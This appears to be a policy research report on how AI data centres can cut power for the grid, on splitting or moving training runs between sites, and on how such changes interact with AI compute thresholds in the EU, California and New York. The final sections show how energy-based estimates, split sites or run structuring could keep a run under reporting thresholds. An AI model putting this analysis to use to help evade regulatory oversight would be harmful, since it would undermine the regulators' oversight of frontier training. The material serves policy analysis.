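A utility needs a cut it can count on, which is smaller than the average cut. The amount available at least 95% of the time was 2.51 megawatts for one hour, 2.32 for four hours and 1.95 for a full day. Longer cuts are smaller because low-priority work sometimes runs short. Spreading the commitment over many clusters helps, but the benefit is limited because their low-priority work tends to dip at the same time.

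Even these figures are right only if every interruption works. The records do not show whether paused jobs had saved their progress or how quickly they stopped. If only half of the eligible power were available in practice, all the amounts would halve.

Li leaves out high-priority training and offline inference (running a model on stored data, with no user waiting) because pausing running jobs might first require checkpointing, moving or restarting them. Together they used about 9.7 megawatts, compared with 6.0 for low-priority work before subtracting idle power. An operator could pause some of this work too if the reward were high enough.

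Postponing jobs that have not yet started would add almost nothing to the power cut. Of the newly arriving high-priority training and offline inference jobs, Li counted only those that had waited at least an hour in the queue, and these averaged 0.008 megawatts. Users might accept longer waits than the scheduler imposed, so the jobs Li left out might also be able to wait.

*Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* simulates delaying batch jobs, using one day of Alibaba records from 2020. The delays cut power by 10.8 to 32.5 kilowatts out of about 540, or 2% to 6%, depending on how much extra delay users would accept. The simulated site could not hold larger cuts as long. At one delay setting, it could hold a 10-kilowatt cut for 340 minutes and a 20-kilowatt cut for 120 minutes.

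### Why the percentages differ

Ember's estimate is lower still, with about 3% of global data-centre capacity able to shift its load by 2030. MIT Climate Policy Center's *Data Centers and the Grid* (2026) models a case in which 60% of the workload can move by up to 12 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a forecast about capacity and the second is a modelling assumption about workload.

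| Source | Share | What provides the cut | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colangelo and colleagues | 25% | Flexible jobs, slowed, shrunk or paused | GPU power of one 256-GPU cluster |
| *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* | 10–40% | Mainly lower-priority jobs | Power of one 96-GPU cluster |
| Li | 12.1% | Low-priority jobs, stopped | GPU power used by jobs at Alibaba |
| Li | 6.35% | The same jobs | Power of the whole facility |
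| *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* | 2–6% | Batch jobs that have not started | Server power on one day in 2020 |
| Ember | 3% | Work moved to another hour or place | Capacity of all data centres in 2030 |
| REA | about 50% | Options including batteries and generators | Load of modern data centres |
| MIT Climate Policy Center | 60% | Work moved by up to 12 hours (an assumption) | Data-centre workload |

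Ember's figure is low mainly because it covers every kind of data centre. Ember expects cloud services, companies' own IT systems and AI inference to take up about 87% of capacity in 2030, and most of that work has to respond to users immediately. Training sites can shift more of their load, but they make up the smallest share of capacity, so a training site could be very flexible without changing the global figure much. The estimate is also uncertain because Ember's full report, *Data centres for grids*, relies on assumptions from other research, as there is little data on what data centres do.

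The gap between Phoenix and Alibaba is more informative, since both figures concern AI chips. In the Phoenix mixtures, between 56% and 100% of GPUs ran jobs that the software could slow. At Alibaba, Li counted only low-priority jobs as flexible, and these used 20% of workload power. Including high-priority training and offline inference would have raised the flexible share to 53.5%, close to the least flexible Phoenix mixture. Much of the gap therefore depends on whether an operator would be willing to slow its important training jobs.

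Li's figure is probably the best guide to how much power a fleet like Alibaba's could offer to cut without users agreeing to slower training. The Phoenix result is closer to what would be possible if they did agree. Neither figure transfers easily to a site that devotes most of its chips to one large run. Such a site might have hardly any low-priority work to stop, or it might be able to cut nearly all its power use by pausing that run.

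### What companies have promised

Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI founded the AI Energy Management Alliance, which launched on 16 September 2026 with 18 members. The others include the AI developer Anthropic, National Grid and the power producers AES and NRG. Members are under public pressure over electricity prices. *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that 84% of Americans worry about data centres raising their bills.

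The alliance wants governments and regulators to give flexible data centres faster access to the grid. Sivaram describes the approach as technology-neutral, so it would reward batteries, on-site generation and slower computing. An AI developer could therefore support it without slowing a training run. Sivaram's company would benefit directly from such rules.

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI made a more specific pledge in *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, promising arrangements to reduce demand at its future campuses when the grid is under strain. Geman's *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (2026) reports that the pledge covers US campuses that OpenAI develops directly, and that the company will agree with each utility on the size, speed and length of the cuts. OpenAI's head of energy policy, John McCarrick, told Geman that the industry had stopped insisting on power 99.999% of the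 time, a standard that allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026) adds that OpenAI does not regard flexibility as a substitute for new power supply and transmission.

The model for the programme is a planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia. Georgia Power, the local utility, expects the site to need about 3,200 megawatts. Under a 25-year agreement, OpenAI will make up to 1,000 megawatts of that (31%) available for demand response. The utility calls this one of the largest such commitments at a single site in the country.

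Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* describes OpenAI as testing the system in Georgia, but the campus has no power to cut yet. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) says power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. For now, the Georgia project is a contract. The evidence that a site can cut its power by adjusting its computing workload comes from clusters thousands of times smaller.

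The public terms also do not specify how OpenAI would reduce its power use. WSB-TV, a local broadcaster, reports that Georgia Power may curtail the power it delivers during peak demand. OpenAI could slow its chips or switch to on-site supply. Georgia Power did not state in its announcement how many hours a year the cuts might last. Campaigners have criticised the agreement's secrecy, and in NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*, a Sierra Club organiser accuses the utility of redacting entire contracts. OpenAI has promised an annual public audit of its commitments at the site.

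None of these promises specifically includes or exempts the largest training runs. The OpenAI programme is for future campuses, but the company already trains frontier models at its campus in Abilene, Texas. In Georgia, if a single run was using less than about two-thirds of the campus's power when a request came, OpenAI could make the full cut by stopping other work. If a run was using nearly all of the power, OpenAI would have to slow that run or supply the missing power itself.

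### Does it pay?

It does not pay to idle AI chips just to save electricity. Suppose that a chip rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the host computer and cooling, and that electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour. (The London cluster drew about 1.35 kilowatts per GPU.) The electricity for one hour then costs:

0.0014 MWh × $80 = $0.11

An owner who idles the chip gives up $2 to save 11 cents on electricity. To break even, electricity would have to cost about $1,430 per megawatt-hour, 18 times the assumed price. If the idle chip still draws 40% of its normal power, the saving falls to about 7 cents and the break-even price rises to about $2,400.

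Slowing the chip can be cheaper than stopping it. If a power cap reduced consumption by 25% and speed by 10%, the owner would lose 20 cents of work per hour and save about 3 cents of electricity. The cap would break even at an electricity price of about $570 per megawatt-hour. These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones depend on the job and the depth of the cap.

*Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* (Ji, Crozier and Liska, 2026) reports similar results from a simulated site that has 400 GPUs and decides when to start 150 jobs over five days. For about $30 per megawatt-hour, the site will shift its cooling to another hour. For $30 to $300, it will also move small jobs that had been filling gaps in the schedule. It starts to reorder or delay other jobs at $600, and does so on a larger scale only above $3,000, because it would lose revenue from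 them. The first few per cent of flexibility may therefore be cheap, but flexibility becomes very expensive once it affects work that would otherwise keep the chips busy.

#### The value of an earlier connection

A faster grid connection can be worth far more than any saving on electricity. Li cites estimates that a large campus can be ready in roughly two years, while the substations and power lines it needs may take five to ten. The utility builds this equipment for the few hours when demand is highest, so a customer that agrees to use less power in those hours may be able to connect before it is finished.

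Colangelo and colleagues cite research that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year would make room for as much as 100 gigawatts of new data centres on existing US grids. Consider a 100-megawatt site on those terms. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it has about 71,000 chips. If it makes the whole cut by idling a quarter of them, the annual loss is:

17,900 chips × 200 hours × $2 ≈ $7 million

Opening one year earlier would bring in:

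71,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.2 billion

This is rental income before the cost of the chips, the building and the electricity, so the gain would be smaller, especially if the owner could have used the chips elsewhere in the meantime. But even if only a tenth of the income were profit, the extra year would pay for about 17 years of cuts.

Sivaram reports that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission directed six regional grid operators to accommodate large customers that accept limits on their power use in return for faster connections. Texas's grid operator is finalising similar rules for controllable data centres.

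#### Compulsory cuts

Governments could also make flexibility a condition of receiving power. Geman reports that a US Senate permitting bill would explicitly let states do so. Such a rule might require few cuts. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, modelled one for Europe that applied for about 130 hours a year (1.5% of the time) and affected 0.6% of data centres' electricity demand. If that demand is fairly steady, data centres would cut their use by about 40% on average during those hours.

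In the model, the rule saves €500 million a year by 2035 because Europe needs fewer power stations. This requires about one terawatt-hour of flexible demand, so the saving is around €500 per megawatt-hour. That is several times the normal price of electricity but well below the cost of idling AI chips, which is $1,430 or more per megawatt-hour. The rule would therefore be good value where sites could respond for less than €500 per megawatt-hour by adjusting cooling, delaying minor jobs or using batteries, but not where they had to stop expensive chips.

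#### The largest runs

Pausing a training run on 100,000 chips for three hours would waste $600,000 of chip time, at $2 per chip-hour, and save at most about $34,000 of electricity. Restarting would waste several more minutes, and the delay to the finished model might matter more to the developer than either sum. In synchronous training, capping the power of only some chips would hold up all the rest, so the operator would have to cap them all together or drop whole groups from the run.

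An operator with other options would therefore probably interrupt its largest run last. But it could still tolerate an occasional interruption to that run if a contract required it, since even a complete stop for 200 hours would take up only 2.3% of a year.

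## How can one run be spread over several sites or moved between them?

An operator that does not want to slow its largest run could move it to another site or split it between several sites. Moving a run takes one large transfer of data, while splitting it in the ordinary way takes a large transfer at every training step.

### Moving a run

A checkpoint of 6 TB is slightly larger than the one for Llama 3 405B. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), copying it takes:

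6 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 480 seconds, or eight minutes

The copy would take 80 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, and somewhat longer in practice because links deliver less than their rated speed. Storage should keep up easily, since even 100 Gbit/s is only 12.5 GB per second.

The destination also needs the training data. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an openly documented run that will use 18 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 72 TB, which would take 96 minutes to copy over the same link. The operator can send the data before stopping the run, so only the checkpoint has to be copied during the pause. Including up to ten minutes for the restart, a planned move between well-connected sites could delay a large run by about 18 minutes.

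Finding free chips at the destination is much harder. A run on 100,000 chips needs about 100,000 suitable chips elsewhere when it stops, and their owner would normally be using them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest data centres have about 300,000 H100-equivalents (other chips are converted into H100s by speed). Few sites could therefore take such a run even if they were empty.

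The chips at the destination must also suit the run. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that developers divide a model among chips so that the largest data exchanges use the fastest links. If the destination has a different network or less memory per chip, the operator has to divide the model differently, and the run may be slower.

Moving is therefore most practical for smaller jobs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network that connects the company's newest AI sites and allocates pre-training, fine-tuning and other work among them to keep the GPUs busy. Marin, the project behind the 18-trillion-token run, has built a scheduler that can use chips anywhere in the world. Both systems look for free chips, but neither description is evidence that a frontier run has moved between sites partway through.

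### Why splitting needs fast links

Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a model with 405 billion parameters and process half the data in each step. Each site ends the step with a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change each weight. The sites have to average their gradients before either can update its copy.

At two bytes per number, each site must send 810 GB for each step, which takes 65 seconds over a 100 Gbit/s link. If computing a step takes 20 seconds, the chips will spend about three-quarters of their time waiting. The sites can start sending before the step is finished, but this shortens the wait by at most 20 seconds. To cut the exchange to one second, they would need about 6,500 Gbit/s. A 100 Gbit/s link is therefore far too slow for splitting the run between sites, although it can move the whole run in eight minutes.

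Household connections are slower still. Epoch AI calculates that ordinary training of a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years at upload speeds of 60 megabits per second.

Developers also divide the model among chips, by layer or within a layer. The chips must exchange intermediate results many times in each step. Avraham and colleagues give typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a machine and tens of gigabytes per second between machines in the same cluster. Operators therefore usually keep these exchanges within a site and divide only the data between sites. They can then build a much faster link between the sites or have the sites exchange updates less often.

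### Linked campuses

Large developers have for years trained single models across more than one data centre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model this way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) says the same of Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but notes that the distances between the sites are not public. They may be short, since SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a group of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska with three about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away.

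NVIDIA has published a test over a longer distance, in which it trained Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre and then on the same number split between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The split run reached more than 96% of the single-site speed. This shows that distance alone slows training only slightly, but 3,072 GPUs is a small cluster by current standards. A larger cluster would finish each step sooner, leaving less time for the exchange between sites unless it also processed more data per step.

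Microsoft is building for much larger runs. Its Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says a direct link connects it to a sister site in Wisconsin. GeekWire, a technology news site, puts the distance at roughly 700 miles. According to TechInformed, Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre to its AI network in a year, and OpenAI is among the network's users. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* quotes a Microsoft manager who describes the sites as supporting "one complex job". This describes the network's purpose, and is weaker evidence than a technical report on a finished model would be.

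#### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* worked out what it would take to split a training run about 100 times the size of Grok 4's across several sites. The plan places data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The data centres would together draw 10 gigawatts and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

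The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. A step can process only so much data before larger batches stop helping, and Epoch AI puts that limit at about 1.1 billion tokens. The required network speed follows from these figures:

- The run needs 2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million steps.
- To finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds.
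- If the exchange may add at most 5%, it has to finish in about 0.25 seconds.
- Light in fibre takes 0.024 seconds to cover 4,800 kilometres.
- At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, which takes 0.19 seconds at 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second.

The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds in total and delays the run by at most five days. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for constructing the data centres and another $150 billion for the chips.

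The calculation is strong evidence that networking would not prevent such a run, but it only assesses feasibility, and the sites are hypothetical. Epoch AI acknowledges that the power plants in the study are unlikely to offer this much capacity. It also expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power for them, because long links add points of failure and the operator would need permits in many places. Future training methods might also require more communication than the network could carry.

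Flexible power contracts would add another difficulty. Epoch AI cites research that the US grid has room for 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they reduce their power for about 22 hours a year. If each of the 23 sites had to stop completely for 22 hours a year, with no two stopped at once, a run that waited for the missing site would lose 506 hours, or 5.8% of the year. If the other 22 sites could continue, it would lose only about 0.25% of the year's computing.

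#### Pooling Europe's chips

For a company, splitting a run is mainly a way to find enough power. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) ask whether splitting could also help Europe train frontier models. They find that it would ease the shortage of power, because utilities are more willing to supply several medium-sized sites than a single enormous one, and the sites can apply for grid connections at the same time. It would also make political agreement easier, since more countries would host part of the project.

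But splitting a run across sites does not increase the number of chips available. The report estimates Europe's operating capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. It projects about 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States by 2030. These counts must be narrower in scope than Epoch AI's, which put the world total at 15.7 million in late 2025, so the ratio between the regions is more informative than the totals.

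On RAND's count, a pooled run could still be large. If every European chip worked on it for 100 days, at a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, the run would perform:

123,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is slightly less than the estimate for Grok 4, and the chips could do nothing else in the meantime. The report recommends that the EU map its spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre, and harmonise permits.

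### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training makes slower links usable. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), in 2023. Every site starts a round with the same weights, θ. It then trains alone on its own data for a set number of local steps, perhaps 100, and arrives at slightly different weights, θₘ. The sites compare how far they have moved and apply the average movement to the shared weights:

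Δₘ = θ − θₘ

New θ = θ − α × (average of all Δₘ)

Here α controls the size of the shared update. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.80. The average change is a decrease of 0.15, so with α = 1 both sites begin the next round at 0.85. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique known as momentum. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, this produces much better models than plain averaging.

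In the example of two sites training a 405-billion-parameter model, 100 local steps of 20 seconds each take about 33 minutes. A 65-second exchange after every 100 steps would use 3% of the time, compared with three-quarters if the sites exchanged after every step.

#### What the method costs in learning

Averaging the sites' separate updates gives a different result from ordinary training because, after the first local step, each site calculates its gradients from different weights. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers could use up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality.

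The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from experiments by Charles and colleagues (2025) that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, matching the quality of an ordinary run would take about six times the compute with 10,000 groups, and about 1.8 times with the 23 sites in the 10-gigawatt plan. On those figures, a company that could afford the sites would do much better to spend $410 million on fibre.

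#### Streaming DiLoCo

The original DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, so the link between sites has to be fast for a short time and then sits idle. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes. First, the sites divide the model into fragments and send each at a different time. With two fragments, each sent every 100 local steps, one could go out at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Second, the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. Third, they compress each number in the update to four bits.

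In simulations of models with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively. The requirement for Streaming DiLoCo hardly grew with model size, because larger models' steps take longer and leave more time for sending data. The evidence on model quality comes from real training, but only with two groups and up to 4 billion parameters.

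The three changes may also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried continuing to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model during the exchange, without fragments or compression. Training became unstable and failed after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The paper concludes that sending the model in fragments probably keeps the full method stable.

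#### Continuing without some of the sites

In both earlier versions, the groups must wait for one another at each exchange, so one failed site can stop the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously. At every step, a central program on ordinary processors collects one of the model's 24 fragments from the available learners. The program needs a response from only one learner, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. It then averages the copies it received and sends the result back while the learners continue training.

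Learners that have processed more data get more weight in the average, and missing learners are left out. When a missing learner returns, it can copy the current state from another learner.

In a test with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips, waiting for every learner kept the chips doing useful work 84% of the time. Accepting the first response raised this to 100%, but the average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding the brief wait kept the figure at 100% and raised the score to 55.3.

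The paper also simulated hardware failures while training a model with five billion parameters on a trillion tokens. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing once a year on average, a chip failed about every 26 seconds. Eight learners still did useful work 88% of the time. The announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares this with 27% for conventional training, but the fairer comparison is with the elastic training that Google already uses, which reached 58%.

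One failure per chip per year is also a pessimistic assumption. Each GPU in Meta's recurring 32,000-GPU job fails about once every nine or ten years. At that rate, a cluster of 1.4 million chips would have failures as often as the paper's simulated cluster of 150,000, for which the figures were 98% with eight learners and 88% with elastic training. The advantage would then be closer to ten percentage points than to thirty, which is still worth having.

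The quality results are more encouraging than the earlier estimate of a 1.5-fold loss. With eight learners, models of two, five and nine billion parameters matched ordinary training on benchmarks. In the comparison Douillard presents, the averages were 64.1% and 64.4%. But small differences in benchmark scores can correspond to a sizeable difference in compute, so these results do not prove that the loss has disappeared. They also come from models far smaller than frontier models.

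Google DeepMind has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected by links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have been over the same links.

### What groups have trained over the internet

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the chips and no central organisation controls the run. They note that no project had fully achieved decentralised training by mid-2025. Both kinds use low-communication methods, and Kryś and colleagues warn that these methods also make compute structuring (dividing a run to avoid a reporting duty) more feasible.

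The largest published run over ordinary internet connections appears to be *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes (30 local steps) and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. To keep the exchange this short, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, compressed to two bits each, and added the remainder to later updates.

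Participants could join and leave freely. On average about 17 contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The organisers had to lengthen the training schedule because fewer participants were available than expected.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. Training over the internet can therefore produce a competent model of this size. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B benefited from newer training data, so the comparison cannot show how much the method itself reduced quality.

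A later run, Pluralis-8B, used much weaker hardware. Avraham and colleagues trained it over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Each participant held only one of the model's seven parts, so its GPU did not need enough memory to hold the whole model. The system compressed the data sent between the parts about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

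This table compares these runs with others. Each compute figure, except the estimate for Grok 4, is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s, over the internet |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Over the internet |
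| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 groups of eight or more B200s, over the internet |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, over the internet |
| Marin (began August 2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion planned | 2.5 × 10²⁴ planned | For comparison |
| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | 5 × 10²⁶ | For comparison |

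Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and about a fifth of what Marin plans to use. Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. Pluralis-8B does not narrow the gap with frontier runs, since it used only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute.

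The later reinforcement-learning stage is easier to spread over the internet, because the machines that generate attempts can work with weights a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. As developers use more of their compute for this stage, a growing share of a frontier model's training could happen far from the main cluster.

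### Following cheap or clean power

There appears to be no published case of a developer shifting a frontier run between regions to follow cheap or clean electricity. The cost of chips probably explains why. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts, and electricity is $40 per megawatt-hour cheaper at another site. Moving the run there would save $5,600 an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, an 18-minute move would cost $60,000 in chip time, so the run would have to stay for about 11 hours to recover that cost.

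The company would also need a second set of 100,000 chips at the other site. Keeping them idle would cost $200,000 an hour, about 36 times the saving. It could use them for other work and swap the two jobs, but then both sites would draw about as much power as before, and the electricity bill would hardly change.

A split run could instead grow wherever capacity became available. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates this by training a two-billion-parameter model with four permanent learners and up to 12 more that join at certain times, imitating a day-night cycle. With the most extra chips, the run used the same total compute but finished in 62% of the normal time, with no clear loss of quality. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80% of the normal time. The experiment varies the supply of spare chips, not the price of electricity. But where chips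 are idle and power is cheaper at night, a run that used those chips would also follow cheap power.

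## Does pausing, stretching or moving a run change what counts towards a legal threshold?

Pausing, stretching or moving a run does not change what counts towards the compute thresholds in the EU and California, because they apply to the total number of operations used to train a model, regardless of when or where the chips perform them. Pauses also do not affect rules about a cluster's capacity, meaning how fast its chips could work if they all ran at once, but the location of the chips can matter. The United States had such a rule until January 2025, and a proposed treaty contains another.

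### Thresholds for total compute

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Their developers must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, current wording). A developer can contest the presumption. The EU amended the act in 2026 but kept this figure. Enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

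"Cumulative" compute covers more than the main phase of training. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces an explanatory passage of the act, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests does not count, nor does compute used for failed experiments that only informed staff.

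These rules don't mention the time between operations or the location of the chips. The developer adds up the operations from separate periods, so a month with no chips running adds zero, and moving to a site with different chips starts a new period. Lower-precision operations count in full, because the Commission counts all operations equally.

The guidelines will guide enforcement of the act, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. They are not law, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

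California's threshold is ten times as high. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model, and a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

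New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in amended form on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it now covers the same models as California's law. The earlier version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, combined the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million.

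A cost condition depends more on how and where a run is carried out than a count of operations does. At $2 per chip-hour, a 10²⁶ FLOP run on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would cost about $139 million. At $1.40, it would cost about $97 million and fall below the cost threshold. Idle hours and regional prices could therefore have affected whether a run met the condition, unless the law fixed a standard price.

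New York's law still refers to location in one respect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal briefing, the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a developer that moved its training elsewhere would still be covered if it offered the model to New Yorkers. The EU act similarly applies to models on the EU market, wherever the developer is established.

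At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also set 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for reporting to the government. President Trump revoked it on entering office, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the two states as regulating without federal legislation in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, counts three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. Its effect on a paused or relocated run would depend on how the final text defined "advanced".

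### One run on several schedules

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 chips, each of which delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on the model's own arithmetic. Together the chips deliver 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site draws 42 megawatts. Over 96 days it uses about 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

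If the developer stops the run for four hours every day, the chips work for the other 20 and need about 116 days to finish. Ten-minute restarts would add one day. This table compares that schedule with some others, excluding restart time.

| Schedule | Duration | Power while training | Energy | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | 96 days | 42 MW | 97 GWh | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Stopped four hours a day, chips off | 116 days | 42 MW | 97 GWh | 10²⁶ FLOP |
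| Stopped four hours a day, chips idling at 40% power | 116 days | 42 MW | 105 GWh | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Capped throughout (25% less power, 10% less speed) | 107 days | 31.5 MW | 81 GWh | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Half as many chips | 193 days | 21 MW | 97 GWh | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Moved to an identical site halfway through | 96 days | 42 MW | 49 GWh at each site | 10²⁶ FLOP |

The legal total is the same in every row. Energy is nearly the same when the operator pauses the run, but the power cap reduces it by a sixth, because capped chips do more work per unit of electricity. The percentages for the cap are illustrative. A regulator who estimated the compute from the energy bill, using the ratio of compute to energy for uncapped chips, would get about 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and conclude that the run was below California's threshold.

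SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP does not cross the threshold. Fine-tuning the model with another 1% of that compute would bring it under the law.

### Thresholds for a cluster's capacity

Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 Gbit/s. Heim and Koessler point out that such a rule covers possession of computing infrastructure, which its owner could use for training or for serving users.

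The order's cluster threshold was based on the theoretical maximum speed of the chips, so pauses and power caps made no difference to it. Each chip in the worked example has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and delivers 40% of that. The cluster of 30,000 chips has a theoretical capacity of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, less than a third of the threshold, even though a run of just over 10²⁶ FLOP would have required a report under the order's model rule. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would have met the cluster threshold even while idle.

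The order assessed each data centre separately, so two linked sites of 60,000 chips each could have worked on one run without either reaching the threshold. Splitting the hardware this way would not have helped with the very largest runs. In Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, even the smallest site has 300 megawatts, enough for more than 200,000 chips.

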